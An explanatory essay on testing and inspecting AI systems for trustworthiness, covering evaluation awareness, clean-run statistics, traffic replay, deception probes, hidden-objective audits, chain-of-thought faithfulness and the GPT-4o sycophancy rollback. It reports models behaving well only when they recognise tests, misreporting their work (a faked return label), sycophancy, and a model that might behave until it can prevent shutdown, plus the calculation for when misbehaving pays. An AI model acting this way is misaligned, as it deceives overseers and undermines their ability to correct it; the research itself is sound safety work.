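If a model behaves well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, it should behave worse in the same test when it can't recognise this. Researchers with access to the model's internals can check. They look for a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model reads tests than when it reads real requests, then weaken that pattern while the model takes the test. The test stays the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the change inside the model.

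According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, clean test runs can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Ten thousand clean runs would have put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, and the rate with recognition suppressed was at least 30 times that.

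The effects of suppression vary among later models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as finding modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour in that model. Deception apparently rose more sharply in Claude Opus 4.7 than in any earlier Claude model. Suppression made Mythos Preview more willing to help people misuse it but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

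A rise in misbehaviour under suppression doesn't prove that the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test. The pattern that researchers weaken may respond to anything odd, and a payments model that stopped detecting oddities would fall for more frauds without being any less honest. The Mythos Preview result would fit this explanation fairly well. But suppression may also be incomplete. If Sonnet 4.5 still mentioned tests in up to 40% of runs, some of its remaining good behaviour may have depended on recognising them. The effect of recognition could therefore be smaller or larger than these experiments suggest, but it is very unlikely to be zero for every model.

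### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose the payments firm thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is badly disposed, meaning that it would divert money if it expected to get away with it. Suppose also that a well-disposed model always passes the test, and that a badly disposed one passes any single run with probability q. After n clean runs, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the model is badly disposed as

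(0.05 × qⁿ) ÷ (0.05 × qⁿ + 0.95)

If a badly disposed model recognises every test and always passes, q is 1 and the answer is 5% for any n. The firm learns no more from a million clean runs than from one, because a good model and a bad one would both pass every time.

If a badly disposed model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, its chance of passing any one run, q, is 0.99. If the runs are independent, its chance of passing 1,000 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. After a model passes all 1,000, the firm's estimate of the probability that it is badly disposed falls from 5% to about 1 in 440,000.

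The optimists' best reply to the whole problem is that tests can work even if a bad model gives itself away only occasionally, because testers can make up for rare slips with more runs. If a bad model slips once in 10,000 runs, a thousand clean runs lower a 5% suspicion only to about 4.5%, but 100,000 lower it almost as far as in the first example. No employer can run that many tests on an employee. If New York's police department staged ten tests of one officer, and a dishonest officer slipped in 1% of such tests, ten passes would lower a 5% suspicion only to 4.5%.

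The calculation depends heavily on the runs being independent, but copies of one model will tend to make the same judgment about the same scene. If the thousand runs come from only 50 scenes, and a badly disposed model slips in 1% of scenes but always behaves the same way in a given scene, it has only 50 separate chances to slip.

Some badly disposed models may also never slip. If one in ten of them never does, those models account for half a percentage point of the firm's original 5%, and clean runs can't reduce that part.

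| Assumption about a badly disposed model | Suspicion after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| It always passes | 5% |
| It slips in 1% of runs, independently | 1 in 440,000 |
| It slips in 1% of scenes, and there are only 50 scenes | 3.1% |
| One in ten such models never slips, and the rest slip in 1% of runs | 0.5%, or about 1 in 190 |

In the last row, nearly all the remaining suspicion is about models that never misbehave during a test. More runs won't reduce that suspicion, which depends almost entirely on how likely the firm thought such a model was before testing.

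Current models probably aren't close to that. Before its safety training, o3 reasoned about grading or monitoring in more than half of its runs in the log scene and misbehaved in nearly all of them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe how a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but draw the wrong conclusion about what the testers want. But developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and train later models to pass them. OpenAI warns that this may favour models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them. After several rounds of this, models that are still badly disposed could slip much less often than such models did at the start.

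### The human substitution test

*The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* proposes a quick check on any plan for testing an AI system. The check is to ask whether the test would still work if the system were replaced by a competent, strategic person who knows that tests happen and has aims of their own.

A test can sometimes be informative even when the person taking it knows it is a test. A translator sitting a French exam has no reason to hide her ability. A review of a financial adviser's work reveals something, but advisers are careful about files they expect someone to read. According to the essay, there is no real test for whether an employee will steal when nobody is looking, so firms install cameras, require two signatures and run audits. Countries don't test whether politicians will resist corruption before they take office, and rely instead on courts,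 term limits and the separation of powers.

The questions people most want answered about AI resemble the ones about theft and power. The argument applies to any system that can work out that a test is possible, may have goals its testers don't share, and can adjust its behaviour accordingly, even if it doesn't think like a person. The essay presents this as a lower limit on the difficulty of testing. A test that wouldn't work on a strategic person works on an AI system only until the system is capable enough to defeat it.

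The essay lists several differences that limit the comparison between AI systems and human employees. Testers can look inside an AI system, rerun a test without the system remembering the last attempt, and control what it knows about its situation much more tightly than with a person. If it has no moral status, they can also test it in ways that would be unacceptable with people. Other differences make AI harder to test. A system may notice details that a person would miss, and copies might coordinate through lasting changes to something they share. Valuable work also involves so many real-world details that imitating it convincingly can be very expensive.

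The ability to rerun tests deserves more weight than its place in a list suggests. It would be fairer to compare an AI system with a strategic employee whose employer could wipe her memory after each test and try again a thousand times. Most embezzlers would surely slip eventually under those conditions. She might know that her employer did this to its staff, as a model may have learned from its training text, and so be on her guard every time. But it is hard never to lapse, and the constant caution would also make her rather slow at her job.

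The essay also understates how much employers test for honesty. Some organisations rely on integrity questionnaires, which are weak, or on staged temptations like the police department's, which are rare. The essay concedes in a footnote that testing political candidates for certain personality traits would probably help, even though people would game the tests.

Another objection is that people rely on long experience of someone's honesty, as when a professor stops checking a student's results. This is largely compatible with the essay's argument, because such experience isn't an exam. The essay's own list of methods that have worked on people starts with monitoring and track records, and also includes independent oversight, incident reporting, and systems designed to be easy to check. The essay adds that a track record becomes less reliable as the stakes rise. For example, a professor who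 trusts a student's lab results hasn't learned much about what the student would do with the university's endowment.

### Situations that testers can't stage

Karnofsky calls the difficulty of telling good behaviour from well-hidden bad behaviour the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row while officials caught many of his rivals using drugs. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used them throughout his career. Similarly, if a developer changes how it trains a model and then sees fewer deceptive answers, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people. It may also have become better at judging when it would be caught, which Karnofsky thinks could be useful if audits in real use were common enough. A model that misbehaves only when it won't be caught poses little danger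 if its work is always checked.

His King Lear problem is about how a system will behave once the checking ends. Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt for him once he has given up his power. They treat him well while he is deciding, but that tells him little about how they will treat him afterwards. An AI system with aims of its own might likewise behave well as long as people could retrain it or shut it down, and stop when it had a chance to prevent them from doing so.

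A simple calculation shows why an opportunity like that differs from an ordinary invoice. Suppose a system thinks there is a probability t that it is in a test. It would gain G by misbehaving if the situation were real and lose L if it were a test. It does better by behaving only if

t × L > (1 − t) × G, which means t > G ÷ (G + L)

When G and L are equal, the system has reason to behave whenever a test is more likely than not. When G is 100 times L, it has reason to behave only if it is more than 99% sure it is being tested. A model could therefore pass up a $40,000 fraud for years because it suspected a test, yet commit a much larger one while equally suspicious. This assumes a calculating system with a fixed aim, which may describe present models poorly, but the King Lear problem is about that kind of system.

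Carlsmith's accessible behavioural profile has the same problem, because it covers only inputs that are safe and available for testing. The firm can safely test its model by giving it control of a real $50, but not a real $50 million. It can pretend to give the model $50 million, but the pretence has to be convincing. Raising the stakes therefore makes a test either more dangerous or harder to fake. The case that most concerns Carlsmith is a chance to take over the world. Testers can only fake that chance, and a capable system would have good reason to doubt it was real.

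Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, compares the overseers of advanced AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire an adult to run it without CVs or references, using an interview or work trial the child invents. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some just want to please the child in the short run, and some want to take the money, but all of them can work out what the child would like to hear.

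AI testers can copy a model, rerun a test from the beginning and look inside the model, but Cotra's child can't do any of this with a candidate. The child would do much better with those powers, at least against candidates who sometimes slip, but they wouldn't help it recognise a slip. If a candidate sold a factory to a friend at half its value, the child might watch the recording repeatedly and see nothing wrong. This is a limited problem for models of roughly human ability, since human accountants can judge most of what a payments model does. It becomes much more serious with systems that do work their overseers can't follow.

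Karnofsky also complained that researchers were like doctors who could study only mice, because they had few AI systems that could deceive their supervisors. Models have since attempted blackmail in tests and reasoned about their graders, so researchers can now study some of these problems directly.

### Replaying real traffic

One response to this problem is to test models on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The work comes from OpenAI, which had enough traffic to use about 1.3 million conversations.

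They compared evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 across real use, replayed conversations and conventional tests.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

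The model identified almost all of the conventional tests as tests, but it labeled replayed conversations as tests only about as often as real ones. The 5% of real conversations it mislabeled came largely from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. If a model can't tell replay from real use, even one with bad motives should misbehave about as often in both. The firm can then apply the rule of three again without knowing anything about the model's motives.

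Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against what happened after release. When the frequency of a disallowed kind of content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure isn't comparable with the validity coefficient of a personnel selection test, for which 0.91 would be very high. Much of the correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, whereas a selection test has to distinguish between individual people.

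For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with a simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been in the previous model. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but was no better on average by the measure they had chosen in advance. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by at least half, replay came closer for 8. Its worst error was for a habit in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

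Replay is harder for a model that takes actions as well as talks, because the tester has to make up the result of any action the old model didn't take. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate these missing results for coding work inside OpenAI. At first, a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood that day, examples of past results and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

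Outsiders usually have no access to a developer's traffic, but an auditor could make rough forecasts from public data. Forecasts based on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The other option is to write more realistic tests. Igor Ivanov, who has built a set of alignment tests called LURE, claims that he made them indistinguishable from real traffic. He also thinks it is acceptable for models to suspect a test during real use, provided they can't tell which situations are tests. That seems right for everyday work such as paying invoices, where a small suspicion is enough to make fraud not worth the risk. It may not be enough when the possible gain is very large.

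Rare failures remain a problem even when the model can't recognise the test. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of a million. The chance is about 10%. Past conversations also include only the opportunities people gave to older models. The payments firm can replay every invoice from last year, when its model could release up to $5,000 without a second signature. But those invoices won't show what the new model would do once the firm removes that limit.

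## Reading what goes on inside the system

Replaying last year's invoices can't show what the payments model would do with a higher limit. If an inspector could tell from the model's internals that it was waiting for a higher limit before acting differently, the firm wouldn't have to raise the limit to find out. Inspectors have no comparable way to examine a bookkeeper's thinking.

People who talk about inspecting a model internally may mean that the developer has the weights, that someone can read the chain of thought, or that someone understands the computation that produced the answer. Every developer has the weights of its own models, and anyone who can see a chain of thought can read it without special training. Understanding the computation would be much more useful than either, but researchers have managed it only for small parts of large models.

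### Having the weights

Someone with a model's weights can calculate exactly what it will do with a given input by running it. But they can't learn what it would do with untried inputs, or find an intention to steal, just by reading the weights file.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, took Pope and Belrose's "white box" claim to be about understanding. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he wrote that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". He thought having the weights was a reason for hope, but that slow progress in interpretability research undermined that hope. The claim was actually about optimisation, so the two sides may not have disagreed about this gap.

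Soares expected that people could eventually work out what goes on inside AI systems, partly because artificial networks are easier to study than brains. But he worried that someone who started to understand a network would probably notice that parts of it were wasteful or did the same work twice, and would then build a more capable one. He expected this to happen well before anyone understood enough to align such a system, so developers would have to stop improving capabilities while the rest of the research caught up.

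He also doubted that humanity's first theory of how these systems think would still hold for a much more capable one. First theories in science usually fail somewhere, and researchers learn from the failure. If this theory fails when a system first gets a real chance to overpower people, researchers may not get another attempt.

Soares's argument is mostly about very powerful systems and whether people will understand them in time. If an inspector can already read something useful in the payments model, the argument gives the firm little reason to ignore it.

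### Shulman's case for lie detectors

Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, was more hopeful in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a system with an elaborate plan to deceive its developers would probably know about the plan, at least some of the time, and would need some way to tell a real opportunity from a test. The system must therefore contain this knowledge somewhere, and developers can try to find it.

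Developers can ask the system to suggest situations in which a copy of it would lie or hide a backdoor in a program. They can then run those situations, see whether the copy misbehaves, and train the system to make better suggestions. They can also find how the system represents the belief that a situation is real, create that belief artificially, and observe how it behaves. The experiments that suppress evaluation awareness work on a similar principle.

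Patel asked whether shocking a man every time a lie detector caught him wouldn't just make him a better liar. Shulman answered that polygraphs pick up bodily signs that people can control. Patel then brought up the communist spies who did useful work on the Manhattan Project while passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Shulman thought this was a poor comparison, because nobody had connected the spies' nervous systems to a signal that slightly changed their brains whenever they helped or hindered the project.

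The most persuasive part of Shulman's case is that developers can test whether a lie detector works. They can train AI systems to do their best to deceive it, for example by claiming that the sky is green, and measure whether it still catches them. If it doesn't, developers and governments will know not to rely on it. Shulman compared this to asking an AI system to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. People can see the banana even if they don't know how the system did it.

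The National Research Council could not ask for an equivalent experiment with spies. But Shulman was describing a research programme, and he didn't claim that a reliable detector existed. He also granted that an AI that could always tell when people would catch it lying might be honest only then. His argument is about systems that sometimes misjudge this. The discussion of retraining covers what happens when developers train a model against a detector.

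### Building a probe

Most lie detectors that researchers have built so far are probes. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations for each token, often several thousand of them. Unlike the weights, activations depend on what the model is reading or writing. A probe turns a list of activations into a score.

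Researchers start by collecting examples of honesty and deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a simple method. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then adds a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the". She then uses the same sentence again, but tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. Since the sentences match, any difference in the model's activations must come from the instruction.

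Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used examples closer to real conversation. Each example gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a fact and a question about it. In some examples, Luikham instructed the model to answer honestly or to deceive. In the others, the model had no instruction to lie, but the scenario gave it a reason to, and a second model judged whether it lied.

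The researcher then runs the model on all the examples and saves the activations from a chosen layer and position in the text. With real activations the lists are long, but two numbers are enough to show what happens next. Suppose honest answers average (1, 3) and deceptive ones (4, 1). The difference between the averages, (3, −2), is a direction that leads from honesty towards deception. The simplest probes score an answer by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in that direction and adding up the results:

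- average honest answer: 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3
- average deceptive answer: 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10

With a threshold halfway between them, at 3.5, a new answer at (3, 2) scores 5 and sets off the alarm. Most researchers use logistic regression instead, which searches for the multipliers that best separate the examples and converts the score into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of multipliers, and b is a constant. The last step is to test the probe on examples not used to fit it.

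This procedure doesn't show what the probe has detected. If the deceptive examples are all shorter than the honest ones, the probe may only be detecting short answers. Researchers can learn more by changing the activations and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Luikham pushed them away from deception while the model wrote. Depending on which direction he used, this made 86% or 97% of the spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 35% for pushes in random directions. The directions therefore probably play some part in causing lies, although few scenarios had produced fabrications in the first place.

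The best directions for changing the model's behavior came from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts. But a probe predicting spontaneous lies at that point was right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is a reason to be cautious about claiming that an accurate probe has found the model's intention to lie, since the activations that worked best for changing behavior barely predicted it.

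### How often probes are right

Probes are good at detecting lies similar to those they were trained on. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested them on models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one example, an activist asks an assistant how the protest planning is going, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deceptive replies, the probes flagged fewer than 3% of truthful ones in every model with more than a billion weights.

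They then tried probes trained on a different collection of lies. The Qwen probes now had to flag more than 30% of the truthful replies to catch 90% of the deceptive ones. The Llama probes did better, but also raised more false alarms than before. At the Qwen rates, if the payments model sent 10,000 truthful messages a month, the firm's false alarms would rise from fewer than 300 to more than 3,000. Real lies might be rare enough to be hard to find among either number of false alarms, as the spies were among the loyal employees.

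Probes can become similarly unreliable when a different model writes the replies. Some of the probes had learned from replies written by other companies' leading models. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied them to replies that a small Llama model had written itself. When the threshold was set to catch nearly all the lies, the probes also flagged more than half of the truthful replies.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied lies about work, which are closer to what the payments firm cares about. They gave models everyday jobs in simulated apps, put them under some pressure, and compared the models' reports with a log of their actions. In one job, the model had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own label file, gave it the original name, and reported that it had sent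 the printable return label.

Their probe for explicit false claims scored 0.979, on the scale on which the imaginary polygraph scored 0.90. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary turns, it caught 19% of the runs that contained such claims. It caught 57% at a 2% false alarm rate and all of them at 5%. There were only 37 such runs, so these figures are rough. Each job took 16 turns on average, which gives an honest model many chances to set off a false alarm.

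The probe also read a different model from the one that had made the false claims. Most of the leading models are closed, so Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of Gemini's work through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The transcripts included the error messages that the false reports contradicted, so the probe may have detected the contradiction, much as a colleague reading the file might. That could still be very useful, especially to a firm that has no access to its model's internals, but it isn't evidence about what Gemini intended.

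Probes can do much worse on a different kind of lie from the one they were trained on. Luikham's probe was right every time on new examples of instructed lying. The best probe trained on instructed lies was right 89% of the time on spontaneous ones, counting honest and deceptive answers equally. Accuracy was 98% when training on spontaneous lies and testing on instructed ones, so researchers might do better to train probes on spontaneous lies. When asked to identify the kind of lie, a probe trained on instructed lies correctly labelled only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

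In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a Mistral model using one collection of lies, then tested them on four very different kinds of lie.

| What the model lied about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it had to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
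| The answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the probe gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies 87% of the time. An inspector couldn't fix this by reversing the probe, because it would then fail on the lies in the first row. The right-hand column shows that the model's activations did contain the necessary information. (The comparison isn't exact, because those probes read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last answer was deceptive.) But to train such a probe, researchers need examples of the kind of lie they are looking for. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't solve the problem, and wasn't the best choice for any of the four.

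There may be no single pattern of deception for a probe to find. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) removed one deceptive direction after another from several models and kept finding more, from about 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others. They also found that probes worked better on larger models. Probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but were right 70–80% of the time on those with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that probes tended to improve as models grew. If this continues, some lies may become easier to detect in the most capable models, at least where researchers have good examples to train probes on.

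### Knowing which examples are lies

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They consider this shortage the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception.

A false statement isn't enough to show that a model is trying to deceive, since the model may be mistaken or may be repeating a trained response. Smith and colleagues compare the trained response to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining gets the door open. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. To find out which a model resembles, researchers have to change what it knows about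 its audience and see whether it adjusts the false statement.

A model may also say something false because it is playing a part. MASK, the collection that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to train some of their probes, contains a scene in which a secret service agent guards classified documents under the White House and the President asks about a breach. Playing the agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that the documents were secure and described its upright posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest. But novelists and actors say false things without deceiving anyone, and the model seems to have treated the scene as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher.

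Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it probably believed them. If so, a dataset that labels Gemini's answer as a lie is mislabelling an honest answer, and a probe trained on that dataset will learn the wrong thing.

Researchers who tested the polygraph on mock crimes knew who was guilty because they had told those people to commit the crime. Similarly, researchers who tell an AI system to lie know which of its statements are lies. With both methods, it is uncertain whether the results apply to real cases.

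Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the difficulty by judging reports against a log and making no claim about intentions. That suits the payments firm in most cases. If its model reports a phone call that it never made, the firm has a problem whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone, and the phone record is better evidence than any probe. But a log can't supply examples of a model that intends to steal later, because everything such a model reports before the theft will be true.

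Probes might still detect strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on complicated ones, as has often happened elsewhere in machine learning, but they think nobody can check this without better examples.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Another way to test inspectors is to hide something in a model and see whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including things no user wanted, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

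Three teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used interpretability tools, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches through the data. The team that failed could only send the model messages. This is good evidence that access helps. It doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams could also search the texts from which the model had learned its bad behaviour, a kind of record that an employer doesn't have for a bookkeeper.

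A game with four teams and one model reveals little about which tools work best, and nobody who knows the answer can play it again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

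With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many different openings of plain text, had the model under investigation continue them, and gave the investigator the results. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that only used the model's outputs. One of them, meant to steer the model towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, as the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on them.

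Some of the internal tools did produce useful evidence. In one set of models, the investigator noticed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can often recognise. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the investigator topics to ask about. But with two of the tools that used only outputs, it succeeded in 15 attempts. In another case, a model secretly cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, and the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

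The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. For the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose bad habits arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted habits may be easier to find, because the training that plants them changes only a small part of the model. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a more capable one would probably make better use of the same tools.

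One of their better internal tools was the activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. It beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 habits. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a related finding about internal representations that a model can put into words. Suppose an inspector finds "forged invoice" among these representations while the payments model labels an invoice genuine. She has good reason to stop the payment and investigate, but she can't yet conclude that the model is lying, since it may have considered forgery and rejected it. If she finds nothing suspicious, she has learned only about the representations that can be put into words, and other parts of the computation may matter more.

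### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is written in words, so a firm that can see it needs no special tools to read it. It is faithful if it describes what led to the answer. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can introduce something that influences the answer and see whether it appears in the chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

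Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates of unfaithfulness with a different test in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that says yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be making up reasons for at least one answer. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of pattern in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in 0.04% when it reasoned before answering.

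The same model was almost perfectly consistent in one test and usually failed to mention what had influenced it in the other. The payments firm should worry more about the omissions, because a manager's remark that the auditors have gone might change what the model does without ever appearing in its reasoning. These measurements are from 2025 models, and the rates for current ones could be quite different.

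An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to an overseer. Smith and colleagues note that models were much less capable when they couldn't write out their reasoning, and that the most sophisticated deception observed still relied on written reasoning. Someone planning a complicated fraud has to keep track of which account the money went to and what he told whom. A model that needs to write such details down will leave evidence, even if it omits many other influences on its behaviour. Monitorability is the researchers' term for how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes or does.

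Smith and colleagues also warned that this might not last, because models are becoming able to do more thinking without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. Anthropic also had doubts about how easy Mythos 5.1 would be to monitor. A firm that relies on reading its model's reasoning therefore needs to check after every update that the reasoning is still useful for monitoring.

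### What anyone can read in a person

| Reading of a model | Nearest counterpart for a person | Reliability today |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | An exact record, but nobody can read intentions from it |
| Chain of thought | Working notes and stated reasons | Useful for complicated plans, but often omits real influences |
| Probe | Polygraph | Good on familiar lies, sometimes worse than guessing on others |
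| Search for hidden habits | Background investigation | Finds some planted habits and misses many |

People's accounts of their own reasons are not very faithful either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Like the models that failed to mention the professor, they may not have known what influenced them. Another disadvantage of a bookkeeper's notes is that she writes down only a tiny part of what she thinks, while a model may write pages about a single invoice.

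The comparison with the polygraph also favours the model, though less than the best scores suggest. Some probes beat the 0.90 that the National Research Council generously assumed for a hypothetical polygraph, but only on familiar kinds of lies. They can do far worse on unfamiliar ones, and nobody can list in advance every kind of lie a model might tell. But a probe can score every message the model sends, while a polygraph examiner tests an employee for only an afternoon. Researchers can also plant a new kind of lie in a copy of the model and check whether the probe detects it.

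People probably read one another better by imagining themselves in the other's place than by using any instrument, and they have had far more practice at this than at inspecting models with tools. A firm that rents its model over the internet usually can't use those tools anyway, because the developer keeps the weights and activations to itself. The firm has to rely on what the developer chooses to report.

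## Undoing and retraining a system

If an update makes the payments model approve invoices it used to query, the developer can restore the previous checkpoint at every firm, or retrain the new version until it queries such invoices again. An employer whose bookkeeper grows careless has no earlier version of her to restore.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback restores the model's earlier weights, so it responds to any situation as it did before the update. The firm's test results and track record for that version then apply again. For this to work, the developer also has to restore everything else that shapes the model's behaviour, such as its standing instructions, its tools and any notes it keeps between tasks. If the faulty version left a note that a certain supplier never needs checking, the restored version may read it and stop checking that supplier.

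A rollback doesn't reverse anything the faulty version did. If the model paid $40,000 to a fraudster, the firm still has to ask the bank to recover the money, and if it emailed a customer list to a stranger, the stranger still has the list. A rollback also restores the old version's faults, including any the update had fixed.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that it supported delusions.

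OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, yet no test in its release process measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

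The user trial was a particularly bad way to detect this fault, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them, so flattery would improve the model's results. The same preference probably helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and the company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

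OpenAI began reversing the update within days of releasing it. The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

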